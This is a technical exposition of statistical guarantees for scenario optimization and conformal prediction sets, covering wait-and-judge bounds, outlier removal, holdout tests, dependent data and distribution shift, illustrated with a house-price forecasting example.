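The measured coverage is higher still because far fewer than d points determine the ellipsoid. With eight outputs and no outliers, the mean violation probability of 0.8% corresponds to about 16 support points, while the guarantee allows for 36. When the method removes batches, it has to fill them out with points that don't support the set. The share of removed points that lay outside the final set was 92% for two outputs, 68% for four and 53% for six, so nearly half of the removals were wasted with six outputs.

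With two outputs, the joint program gave the smallest sets, with a mean area of 0.091 compared with 0.111 for the split method, which used half the data to fit the ellipse's shape. From four outputs onwards, the split method gave the smallest sets. With six outputs, the mean volume was 0.051 for the joint program, 0.019 for the penalty version and smaller still for the split method. The 2.7-fold difference in volume between the first two corresponds to axes only about 18% longer, but the ranking is clear. With ten outputs, d is 55, and the joint program could still give a guarantee, but only if no points were dropped. The penalty version would need at least 2,121 calibration points.

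These comparisons assume that the user must estimate the shape from the calibration data. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that split conformal prediction can also estimate it from the data used to train the predictor. The forecaster could fit an ellipse to the errors on her older batch of sales, then use all 1,000 calibration sales to set one threshold, with d = 1 and 29 outliers. This works best if she has older sales that she didn't use to fit the pricing formula, because errors on training data may have a different shape from errors on new data.

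## Guarantees that count the determining points after calibration

In the supply-chain experiment, only about 16 calibration points determined the ellipsoid for eight outputs, but the guarantee allowed for 36.

Campi and Garatti (2016), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, propose fitting the set first and judging it afterwards. The user solves the program, counts the points that determine the solution, and looks up a guaranteed violation probability for that count. The count is the complexity of the solution, s. For a nondegenerate program it equals the number of support points. The guarantee has the form:

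P(V ≤ ε(s)) ≥ 1 − β

The user fixes β and the function ε(s) before calibration, and the data determine which value of the function applies. The confidence refers to the whole procedure, not to calibration sets with a particular s. In a convex program every support point lies on the edge of the set, so the user can find s by removing the edge points one at a time and re-solving the program each time.

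In one example, Campi and Garatti drew 1,000 points in 100 dimensions and fitted the smallest sphere around them. The sphere has 100 centre coordinates and a radius, so d = 101. With β = 10⁻⁶, the 2008 theorem guarantees only that the sphere misses at most 15.2% of new points. But only s = 28 points determined the sphere, and ε(28) is 6.7%. The points came from a known Gaussian distribution, so they could check the true violation probability, which was 3.7%. In 500 repetitions, s was always between 20 and 43. The violation probability never exceeded ε(s) and was 44% of it on average.

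### Why s can't simply replace d

If the program had been fully supported with d = 28, solving B(27; 1000, ε) = 10⁻⁶ would have given ε = 6.0%, slightly better than 6.7%. That equation can't be used with an observed s of 28, because s depends on the sample. A solution may have few support points only because the sample missed a rare kind of data point.

Campi and Garatti prove this with a counterexample. In one version of it, the program has two parameters, c and h, and minimises h. Most data points require h ≥ u + c², with u drawn between 0 and ½. A small share p of the points require h ≥ 1 + |c − z|, with z drawn between 0 and ½.

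If the sample contains no rare points, the common point with the largest u determines the solution. If it contains exactly one, that point alone determines the solution, with c = z and h = 1. In both cases s = 1, and practically every new rare point violates the solution, so V is at least p. The probability that a sample contains at most one rare point is B(1; N, p).

Replacing d with s = 1, for N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, gives (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻⁶, so ε = 1.37%. If p is just above 1.37%, this bound is false for every sample with at most one rare point. Such samples occur with probability 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, about 15 times the stated β.

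### The equation for ε(s)

A valid ε(s) has to be somewhat larger. In the form used by Garatti and Campi (2024), in *Non-convex scenario optimization*, it is the only solution between 0 and 1 of:

(N choose s)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ˢ = (β/N) · Σ (m choose s)(1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ˢ, summed over m = s, …, N − 1

When s = N, ε(s) is 1. The 2016 version differs only in that the fraction has N + 1 instead of N and the sum has one more term.

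The proof extends the one for fully supported programs. Fit the program to s fresh points, and let Fₛ(v) be the probability that all s are support points and the violation probability is at most v. A sample of m points then has exactly s support points with probability:

(m choose s) ∫ (1 − v)ᵐ⁻ˢ dFₛ(v)

Every sample has some number of support points, so for each m these probabilities add up to 1 over all s. For the N calibration points, the claim V ≤ ε(s) is false with probability:

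Σ (N choose s) ∫ (1 − v)ᴺ⁻ˢ dFₛ(v), summed over s and integrated over v > ε(s)

The equation for ε(s) ensures that, for every v above ε(s), the factor (N choose s)(1 − v)ᴺ⁻ˢ is at most β/N times the sum of (m choose s)(1 − v)ᵐ⁻ˢ over the smaller sample sizes m. When we replace the factor with this bound, each of the N sample sizes from 0 to N − 1 contributes at most β/N, so the total is at most β.

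An identity in Garatti and Campi, in *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach*, turns the equation into one that is easier to compute:

Nε · P(exactly s successes in N trials) = β · (1 − B(s; N, ε))

Each trial has success probability ε, and the last factor is almost 1 when β is small.

Suppose the forecaster fits a band with 50 parameters to her 1,000 sales, with β = 10⁻⁶, and finds that 20 sales determine it. At ε = 0.055, the probability of exactly 20 successes is 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplying by Nε = 55 gives 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, so ε(20) is 5.5%. If only ten sales determine the band, ε(10) is 3.8%. With d = 50, the bound is 8.9% in both cases.

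| s | ε(s) | Guaranteed coverage | ε if the program were fully supported with d = s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8% | 96.2% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 5.5% | 94.5% | 4.8% |
| 28 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 6.0% |
| 50 | 9.8% | 90.2% | 8.9% |

No distribution-free rule can guarantee a smaller ε than the one in the last column. Adding 30 parameters that have no effect to a fully supported program with 20 parameters gives a program with d = 50 but s = 20 in every sample. The 2008 formula with d = 20 gives its exact failure probability. A better theory could therefore reduce ε by at most the difference between the two ε columns, which is less than one percentage point here.

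ε(s) is smaller than the bound for d = 50 if the forecaster counts at most 43 determining sales, and slightly larger if she counts more. If she wants to compute both and report the smaller one, she has to divide β between them. Campi and Garatti left open whether some rule could improve on the fixed bound for some values of s without being worse for any other.

### Bounding the violation probability from below

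The complexity also indicates when a set is likely to be larger than necessary. *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization* (Garatti and Campi, 2019) studies the joint distribution of s and V. It compares two programs with the same N and d but very different distributions of the violation probability. In both, V stays close to a value predicted from s.

Their two-sided theorem gives an interval that contains V with confidence 1 − β. It adds to the right-hand side of the equation for ε(s) a second sum, over sample sizes from N + 1 to 4N, and assigns half of β to each sum. The equation then has two solutions, which give the ends of the interval. A negative lower end becomes 0. For β = 10⁻⁶ and s equal to 2% of N:

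| N | s | Interval for V |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.4–5.6% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1.3–2.9% |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 1.7–2.3% |

In their 2021 conference paper on consistency, Garatti and Campi prove that the intervals centre on s/N as N grows. For s ≥ 1, each end lies within a constant times

(√s · ln(1/β) + √s · ln s + 1)/N

of s/N. If s stays fixed, the interval narrows like 1/N. If s grows in proportion to N, it narrows like ln(N)/√N, and this rate holds uniformly over all values of s. With 1,000 points the interval is still lopsided, extending 3.6 percentage points above s/N and 1.6 below.

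The ratio s/N is therefore a consistent estimate of V for any nondegenerate program. This agrees with the earlier result that the mean violation probability equals the expected fraction of N + 1 points that are support points.

An earlier bound by Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) also used the observed complexity and covered nonconvex programs, but it is looser. For N = 1,000, s = 20 and β = 10⁻⁶, it gives 11.2%, about twice ε(20). More data would not close the gap, because this bound never falls below about 9.5% if s stays at 2% of N.

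### Leaving points outside at a penalty

The forecaster can also let the optimisation decide how many sales to leave outside. For the straight strip she solves:

minimise h + ρ · Σ ξᵢ over a, b, h and ξ ≥ 0, subject to |yᵢ − (a + bxᵢ)| ≤ h + ξᵢ for every i

This is constraint relaxation, where ξᵢ is the distance by which sale i lies outside the strip and ρ is the penalty per euro of that distance. Widening the strip by one euro adds one euro to the objective and subtracts ρ euros for each sale outside, so at most 1/ρ sales are outside at the optimum. With ρ = 0.08, at most 12 sales are outside.

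Every sale outside the strip counts towards s, along with any other sales needed to reproduce the solution. Garatti and Campi (2023) prove this in *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup* by treating the number of outside points as part of the solution. A new point outside the set then always changes the solution, as the theory requires, and any group of points that reproduces the solution must include all the outside points.

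If 12 sales lie outside the strip and three on its edge determine its position, s is 15 and ε(15) is 4.7% for N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶. The share of sales outside, 1.2%, is too optimistic an estimate of V because the optimisation chose the strip to fit these sales. The 2011 theorem of Campi and Garatti also gives 4.7% for d = 3 and k = 12, and the batch rule gives 4.0%. With so few parameters, counting afterwards therefore doesn't improve the guarantee, but the forecaster needn't fix the number of outliers in advance.

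The forecaster can also use the same fit to guarantee coverage for narrower strips around the same centre line. She counts the sales outside the narrower strip and any others needed to reproduce the original fit, and adds one if none of those others lies exactly on the narrower strip's edge. Suppose 40 sales lie outside the narrower strip and include all 15 that determined the fit. Then s is 41, and the guaranteed coverage is 91.4%. She has to decide beforehand which sale, ranked by distance from the centre line, will set the narrower width. If she wants guarantees for several widths at once, she adds up their β values.

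### Trying several penalties

The forecaster rarely knows in advance which ρ will give a good strip, but she can try M values and compare the results. As with bands built from different features, the β values add up, so she uses β/M for each ρ to keep the overall confidence at 1 − β.

Lützow and colleagues apply this rule in multi-variable conformal prediction. The user fixes a list of penalties before calibration, solves the program for each one and computes ε(s) with β/M. The user then chooses the solution with the smallest penalty among those that meet the target coverage.

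ε increases only slightly with the number of penalties. For N = 1,000, s = 20 and an overall β of 10⁻⁶, it is 5.5% with one penalty, 5.8% with ten and 6.2% with a hundred.

Their adaptive search, which fitted the union of three ellipses in the car experiment, chooses each penalty after seeing the previous results. It divides β by the number of penalties tried so far, which leaves out those it would have tried on different data. A search with a fixed rule and ten yes-or-no steps can reach at most 1,023 penalties. Dividing β by 1,023 would cover all of them and raise ε(20) to 6.5%.

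### Counting after discarding a fixed number of points

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Interval Prediction Model Identification with A Posteriori Reliability Guarantee*, combine the observed count with freely chosen outliers. The user drops k points, fits the band to the rest and counts its s support points. Their equation for ε is then very nearly:

(N + 1)ε · (s + k choose k) · P(exactly s + k successes in N trials) = β

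The binomial coefficient accounts for the choice of outliers, as in the 2011 theorem. Wang and colleagues omit the proof, but the argument for ε(s) extends to this case if every dropped point lies outside the final band.

An interval predictor with an ellipsoid of weights was fitted to 300 simulated points, and three points were removed greedily. Twelve of the other 297 were support points. With β = 10⁻⁶, the guaranteed coverage was 82.4%, and the band contained 94.5% of a million new points. In all 1,000 repetitions, the guaranteed coverage was below the measured coverage.

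Wang and colleagues compare their guarantee of 82.4% with 44.9% from an older bound that uses d = 31, but little of this improvement comes from counting support points. Their d includes all 25 entries of a symmetric 5 × 5 matrix, of which only 15 are free, so d should be 21. The 2011 theorem gives 79.3% for d = 21 and k = 3, so counting support points adds about three percentage points. If a penalty had left the same three points outside the set, s would be 15, the bound would have no binomial coefficient, and the guarantee would be 84.9%.

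### Programs that aren't convex

In a nonconvex program, a calibration point can affect the solution without lying on the edge of the set. Suppose a much smaller set exists elsewhere in the parameter space, but two sales fall outside it. Removing either sale changes nothing, but removing both makes the solution jump to the smaller set. Neither sale is a support point, so counting support points would miss both.

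Garatti and Campi therefore define s as the size of the smallest group of calibration points that reproduces the solution. With this definition, they prove that the same ε(s) is valid without convexity or nondegeneracy. The calibration points must still be independent draws from one distribution. As with Berger's bounds, the order of the points must not matter, and adding points that the set already contains must not change the solution. Garatti and Campi also require that adding a point outside the set changes the solution.

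The theorem therefore covers programs with whole-number choices, as well as distributions in which some data points have positive probability.

The lower bound on V doesn't hold under this generalisation. Suppose the data can take only 50 values and the sample contains all of them. No new point can then fall outside the set, so V is 0, but it may still take 20 points to determine the set. For N = 1,000, the two-sided theorem would wrongly imply that V is above 0.4%.

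If s can never exceed d, the user can put s = d in the equation and solve it for β before calibration. Berger improves slightly on this bound by putting the whole weight on the single sample size that works best, instead of giving each smaller sample size a weight of β/N as the proof above does.

### When s is only an estimate

Finding the exact s for a nonconvex program can require solving it for an enormous number of subsets. An upper bound on s is enough, because ε(s) increases with s and overcounting only makes the guarantee more conservative. Garatti and Campi's 2023 paper describes a simple way to get one. The user removes the points inside the set one by one, restoring each point whose removal changes the solution. The points that remain, together with those outside the set, reproduce the solution, so their number is at least s.

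The structure of some programs limits s. *Robust non-convex optimization with structured constraints*, by Gallo, Falsone and colleagues, derives limits that the user can compute before solving the program, for constraints that separate the parameters from the random quantities. In follow-up work, Gallo, Falsone and colleagues (2026) treat random terms that are added to the constraints, and their certificates also apply to solutions that may not be optimal.

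When the uncertainty is additive, θ need not be optimal for the guarantee to hold. Suppose each data point imposes r inequalities of the form gⱼ(θ) + wⱼ ≤ 0, where only the numbers wⱼ are random. If θ satisfies all the sampled constraints, a new point can violate it only if one of its wⱼ exceeds the largest sampled value for the same j. Those r largest values solve a convex program with r parameters, so β = B(r − 1; N, ε) is valid for any θ that satisfies the sampled constraints, however complicated the functions gⱼ are.

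An undercount is more serious because it invalidates the certificate. If the forecaster counts 20 determining sales when there are 25, she claims 94.5% coverage, but the theorem supports only 93.7%. The adaptive search of Lützow and colleagues can undercount. It estimates s as the number of points outside the set plus the number of parameters, which is large enough for the exact solution of a convex program. The union of three ellipses isn't convex, so the number of determining points may exceed the estimate. The solver may also return a local solution instead of the best one, and then the estimate can be too small even for a single ellipse.

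## What the confidence level means, and when it fails

Suppose the forecaster calibrates one threshold on her 1,000 sales, leaves out 29 and reports a band with ε = 0.05 and β = 0.001. The 99.9% confidence level describes how often, over repeated draws of the calibration data, her method produces a band that covers at least 95% of new sales. It is not the probability that this particular band does so, because this band's coverage is already a fixed, unknown number.

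The difference matters when a sample looks unusual. Let A be anything she might notice in the data, such as an oddly small number of determining points. The probability of a failure given A is the probability of both together divided by the probability of A, so:

P(coverage < 1 − ε, given A) ≤ β/P(A)

If β is 10⁻⁶ and A occurs in at least 1% of samples, the probability of failure given A is at most 10⁻⁴. If A occurs in one sample in a million, the bound is 1, which is uninformative. The user usually can't tell which case applies, because P(A) depends on the unknown distribution.

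### Risk given the observed complexity

*On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization* (Garatti and Campi, 2023) studies the case where A is the event that the complexity s takes a particular value. It proves that no useful conditional guarantee holds for every distribution.

The program that showed why s can't replace d also shows this. It had two kinds of data points, and s was 1 whenever the sample contained at most one point of the second kind. Now let 90% of the distribution be of the second kind, with N = 20. A sample has s = 1 with probability 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁸, but whenever this happens, practically every new point of the second kind violates the solution, so V is at least 0.9. If the share rises towards 100%, so does V. For any ε below 1, there is therefore a distribution with:

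P(V ≤ ε, given s = 1) = 0

This is consistent with the guarantee based on ε(s), which limits how often low complexity and high violation probability occur together, since in the example they hardly ever do. The guarantee doesn't limit how often the violation probability is high among samples with low complexity.

A conditional statement needs some prior information, and Garatti and Campi show that a modest amount is enough. Let p be the probability that a sample has complexity h. It depends on the unknown distribution, so the user describes her uncertainty about p with a prior. Let b be the largest probability, over all the distributions she considers possible, that s = h and V > ε occur together. Then:

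P(V ≤ ε, given s = h) ≥ 1 − E[min(p, b)]/E[p]

The expectations are over the prior. The bound holds because, for any one distribution, the probability that both s = h and V > ε is at most the smaller of p and b. Averaging over the prior and dividing by E[p], the overall probability that s = h, gives the result. For nondegenerate convex programs, b is at most (N choose h)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ʰ, and the paper also derives a sharper limit.

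The user needs a prior only for how often each complexity s occurs, which is far simpler than a prior over all possible data distributions. In one example, N = 2,500, s = 10 and the prior is uniform over the possible distributions of s. With d = 10, the probability that V is at most 1% is at least 99.8%. With d = 1,000, this lower bound drops to 6%, because the prior makes any particular value of s rare. Raising the threshold ε on V from 1% to 1.5% increases the bound to 99.9%, even with d = 1,000.

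Garatti and Campi also tested the method on 68,040 images described by 25 numerical features. They fitted the smallest box (d = 50) around 500 of the images and found s = 13. With a uniform prior, the violation probability V was almost certainly below 7%. They repeated the fit 10,000 times with different images, and in the runs with s = 13, the measured violation probabilities agreed with the bound.

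### Counting the outliers afterwards

The binomial formula for one threshold requires the forecaster to fix k before she sees the scores. She may still drop fewer points than planned, because a smaller k gives a wider band that contains the planned one. If she has fixed ε = 0.05 and a maximum of 29 outliers, β = 0.00072 still holds for any smaller k. But she would be wrong to choose k from the data and then solve B(k; N, ε) = β for ε as if k had been fixed.

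Choosing k after seeing the sample can raise the failure probability above β, even with only two calibration points. With β = 0.1, the formula gives ε = 68.4% for k = 0 and 94.9% for k = 1. Each bound fails in 10% of samples, but at least one of them fails in 17%. For any given distribution, there is a rule for choosing k that picks a failing bound whenever there is one, so it fails in 17% of samples.

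In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, for example, Lin and Bansal (2023) check a neural network's estimate of the starting states from which a controller can keep a system safe. They draw N states from the estimated safe set, simulate each one, and put the number that turn out unsafe, k, into the binomial sum. For three cars avoiding each other, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states were unsafe, so they concluded with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the set is safe.

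Lin and Bansal's proof treats the unsafe states as constraints that a scenario program discards. O'Sullivan and colleagues objected that the theorem needs the number of discarded constraints, k, to be fixed in advance, while Lin and Bansal determine it only after observing all the samples. In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak raised the same objection to the conformal version of the argument, and Coppola and Mazo also raised it.

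The objection to the proof is correct, but the 99.979% is still valid if the safe set was chosen before the states were drawn. Each state is then an independent test of a fixed set, so k has a binomial distribution. Solving B(k; N, ε) = β for ε gives the upper limit of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a probability. Coppola and Mazo recommend intervals of this type as the replacement. Lin and Bansal also claim that the safe share of the set follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. Choosing the set in advance doesn't justify that claim, because the safe share of a fixed set is a single number.

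Lin and Bansal also search for a large safe set that meets a target ε. If they test several candidate sets on the same samples, the β values add up. Their usual β is 10⁻¹⁶, so a million candidates fixed in advance would bring the total to only 10⁻¹⁰.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak repair the calibration argument with a union bound. There are N + 1 possible counts, from 0 to N. If each statement has a failure probability of at most β/(N + 1), all of them hold together with confidence 1 − β, so the user can pick any k after seeing the data. She solves:

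B(k; N, ε) = β/(N + 1)

Suppose the forecaster decides to drop 29 of her 1,000 errors after looking at them. With β = 0.001, each possible count gets a failure probability of about 10⁻⁶, so ε is 6.2% and she can guarantee 93.8% coverage, compared with 95.1% if she had fixed k = 29 beforehand. For Lin and Bansal's much larger sample, the same correction would raise the bound on the unsafe share only from 0.021% to 0.024%, even though it divides β by 3.7 million.

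### Testing a finished set on fresh data

The holdout method avoids the correction by leaving the set alone. The user fixes a prediction set, draws M fresh points, counts the k that fall outside, and solves B(k; M, ε) = β. It uses the same binomial sum as calibration with one threshold, but the user chooses and observes different things:

| | Calibration of one threshold | Fresh test set |
|---|---|---|
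| The user chooses | N, ε and β, which determine k | the set, M and β |
| The data determine | the threshold, and so the size of the set | the count k, and so ε |
| The guarantee concerns | whichever set the method returns | the one set under test |

Suppose the forecaster tests a finished band on 1,000 fresh sales with β = 0.001. She can claim 95.1% coverage if 29 sales fall outside the band, but only 93.1% if 45 do. Calibration would have given her the 95% she asked for, but with a width she couldn't know in advance. The confidence level in a holdout test still refers to repeated draws, here of the test data.

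In an experiment by Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak with 1,500 points and β = 10⁻⁹, the holdout method gave an average ε of 2.26%, compared with 2.80% for calibration with the union bound. The two values apply to slightly different sets, because calibration also moves the boundary.

A test set uses up data that could have helped to fit the set. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, divided 3,000 simulated points between fitting and testing. They compared the results with a wait-and-judge bound, which counts the determining points after a fit to all 3,000. The two systems were a chaotic oscillator and a model of a quadrotor drone, with β = 10⁻⁹:

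| Points for fitting | Points for testing | ε, oscillator | ε, quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,900 | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| 2,900 | 100 | 21.4% | 18.7% |
| 3,000 | none (wait-and-judge) | 3.5% | 5.1% |

A set fitted to 100 points misses too much of the distribution. With only 100 test points, ε can't be below 18.7% even if none of them falls outside the set. The three middle splits gave an ε 31% to 63% lower than wait-and-judge did, for sets of nearly the same size. They also took less than a minute, while wait-and-judge took 22 minutes for the oscillator and five and a half hours for the quadrotor because it solves the program again for each point it removes. A user who tries several splits and reports the best ε has to divide β among them.

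These programs aren't convex, so Campi and Garatti's 2008 theorem doesn't apply to them. Where it does apply and d is small, testing on held-out data can give a weaker guarantee. The forecaster's straight strip around all 1,000 sales has a guaranteed coverage of 98.8% at β = 0.001. If she fits the strip to 500 sales and tests it on the other 500, about three of those will fall outside on average, and with three outside she can guarantee only 97.4%.

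### Choosing the predictor on the calibration data

A pricing formula flexible enough to fit every calibration sale exactly has zero error on those sales, so the calibrated half-width is also zero and the band misses almost every new sale. Choosing the better of two formulas by their calibration errors is a milder form of the same mistake.

If the forecaster has a finite list of formulas before she sees the calibration data, she can divide β among them, as she did for bands with different features and values of d. At ε = 0.05 and β = 0.001, she may drop 29 sales with one formula, 25 for each formula with ten, and 22 for each with a hundred. She can then calibrate all the formulas and use whichever gives the narrowest band.

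It doesn't work for a formula with continuously adjustable coefficients, because the list would be infinite. She then has to fit the coefficients on other data or include them in the scenario program, where they count towards d. A fresh test set is simpler to justify because she can choose the band in any way, as long as she stops changing it before the test.

Repeating the calibration causes the same problem. If she draws ten calibration sets and keeps the narrowest of the ten bands, the chance that it falls short of the target coverage can be as high as 10β.

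### Dependent data

The confidence statements based on the binomial sum and the guarantee based on ε(s) both require independent points. Exchangeability is enough for the average guarantees for one calibrated threshold, for a convex program that keeps every point, and for removal rules that satisfy Calafiore's stability assumption.

A confidence statement can sometimes still hold in a different form when the data are exchangeable but not independent. In *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, Marques F. (2023) proves this for a single threshold and an infinite exchangeable sequence of points without tied scores. The share of future points inside the set converges to a random value with the same Beta law as for independent data. By de Finetti's theorem, such a sequence behaves as if someone first drew a distribution at random and then drew independent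 points from it. The Beta law describes the coverage under the distribution that was drawn.

For example, suppose the forecaster picks an estate agency at random and buys all her records from it. If the sales within each agency are independent, the confidence statement holds for this agency's future sales. It does not hold for the whole market, however many records she buys, because other agencies may handle different houses.

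Marques F. also gives the exact distribution for a finite batch of future points. With N = 1,000 and k = 29, a batch of 100 new sales has about a 9% chance of including six or more outside the band. Coverage below 95% in a single batch is therefore weak evidence that the band is bad, even though its guarantee has 99.9% confidence.

Sales that follow one another in time need a different remedy. If sales at least five places apart in the record are independent, the forecaster can keep every fifth one. This leaves N = 200, so for 95% coverage at β = 0.001 she may drop only one sale instead of 29. *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) keeps all the data and extends bounds based on the VC dimension to scenario programs with dependent points, but the user still needs to know an upper bound on that dimension.

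### A changed distribution

No choice of β protects against a market that changes after calibration. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) studies this problem for parked electric cars that serve as a shared battery, where drivers may begin to leave at different times than they used to. The paper notes that provable guarantees are extremely difficult without some connection between the old and new distributions. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

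A simpler correction uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most ρ, the coverage of any fixed set changes by at most ρ. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) uses this to show that the coverage in both the average guarantee and the one with explicit confidence falls by at most ρ. If the forecaster allows for ρ = 0.02, her guaranteed coverage falls from 95% to 93%. To keep 95%, she has to calibrate for 97%, so at β = 0.001 she may drop only 14 sales instead of 29. She can't determine the future ρ from her calibration data, so she has to assume a value or estimate it from newer sales.

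*Available Guardrails* (2026) measures how well several remedies work for systems that answer a request only when their confidence is high enough. Certificates for these systems concern precision, the share of answered requests that are correct, but they also assume that the distribution does not change. In one test, the share of requests outside the system's scope rose from 6.25% in the evaluation data to 30%, and precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix raised precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

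Reweighting does not help when the inputs stay the same but the correct outcomes change, such as when all house prices rise. In the tests, recalibrating on new labelled data restored precision to 91.3% after a 5% shift, but roughly halved the share of requests answered. After a 10% shift, the recalibrated system answered no requests. Monitoring was slow to detect smaller changes. After 2,000 checks, it had a detection rate of only 11.3% for a 2.5% shift.

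### Good average coverage, poor coverage for some inputs

Even when every assumption holds, coverage is an average over inputs, so it can be too low for villas, and more data won't correct that if the band has the wrong shape. Bian and Barber (2022) stress in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* that a guarantee with explicit confidence over the calibration data is very different from a guarantee for particular inputs.

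For a few large groups, the forecaster can calibrate a separate threshold for each. *Learn then Bet* (2026) describes the corresponding method for classification, calibrating each class on its own data. Each group then has a smaller N. If 143 of the 1,000 sales are villas, then for ε = 0.05 and β = 0.001 the villa threshold can't leave out any of them, since B(0; 143, 0.05) is already 0.00065. If she wants the guarantees for villas and ordinary houses to hold together, she has to add their β values.

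A group with fewer than 135 sales is too small to guarantee 95% coverage at β = 0.001, even if the threshold leaves out none of them. A buyer may want a guarantee for houses of exactly 143.7 square metres, but the records may contain none. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives methods for large regions of the input space and proves that some finer forms of conditional coverage are impossible without further assumptions. The forecaster can let the band widen with floor area, which may even out the coverage, but the guarantee still applies only to the average over all houses.
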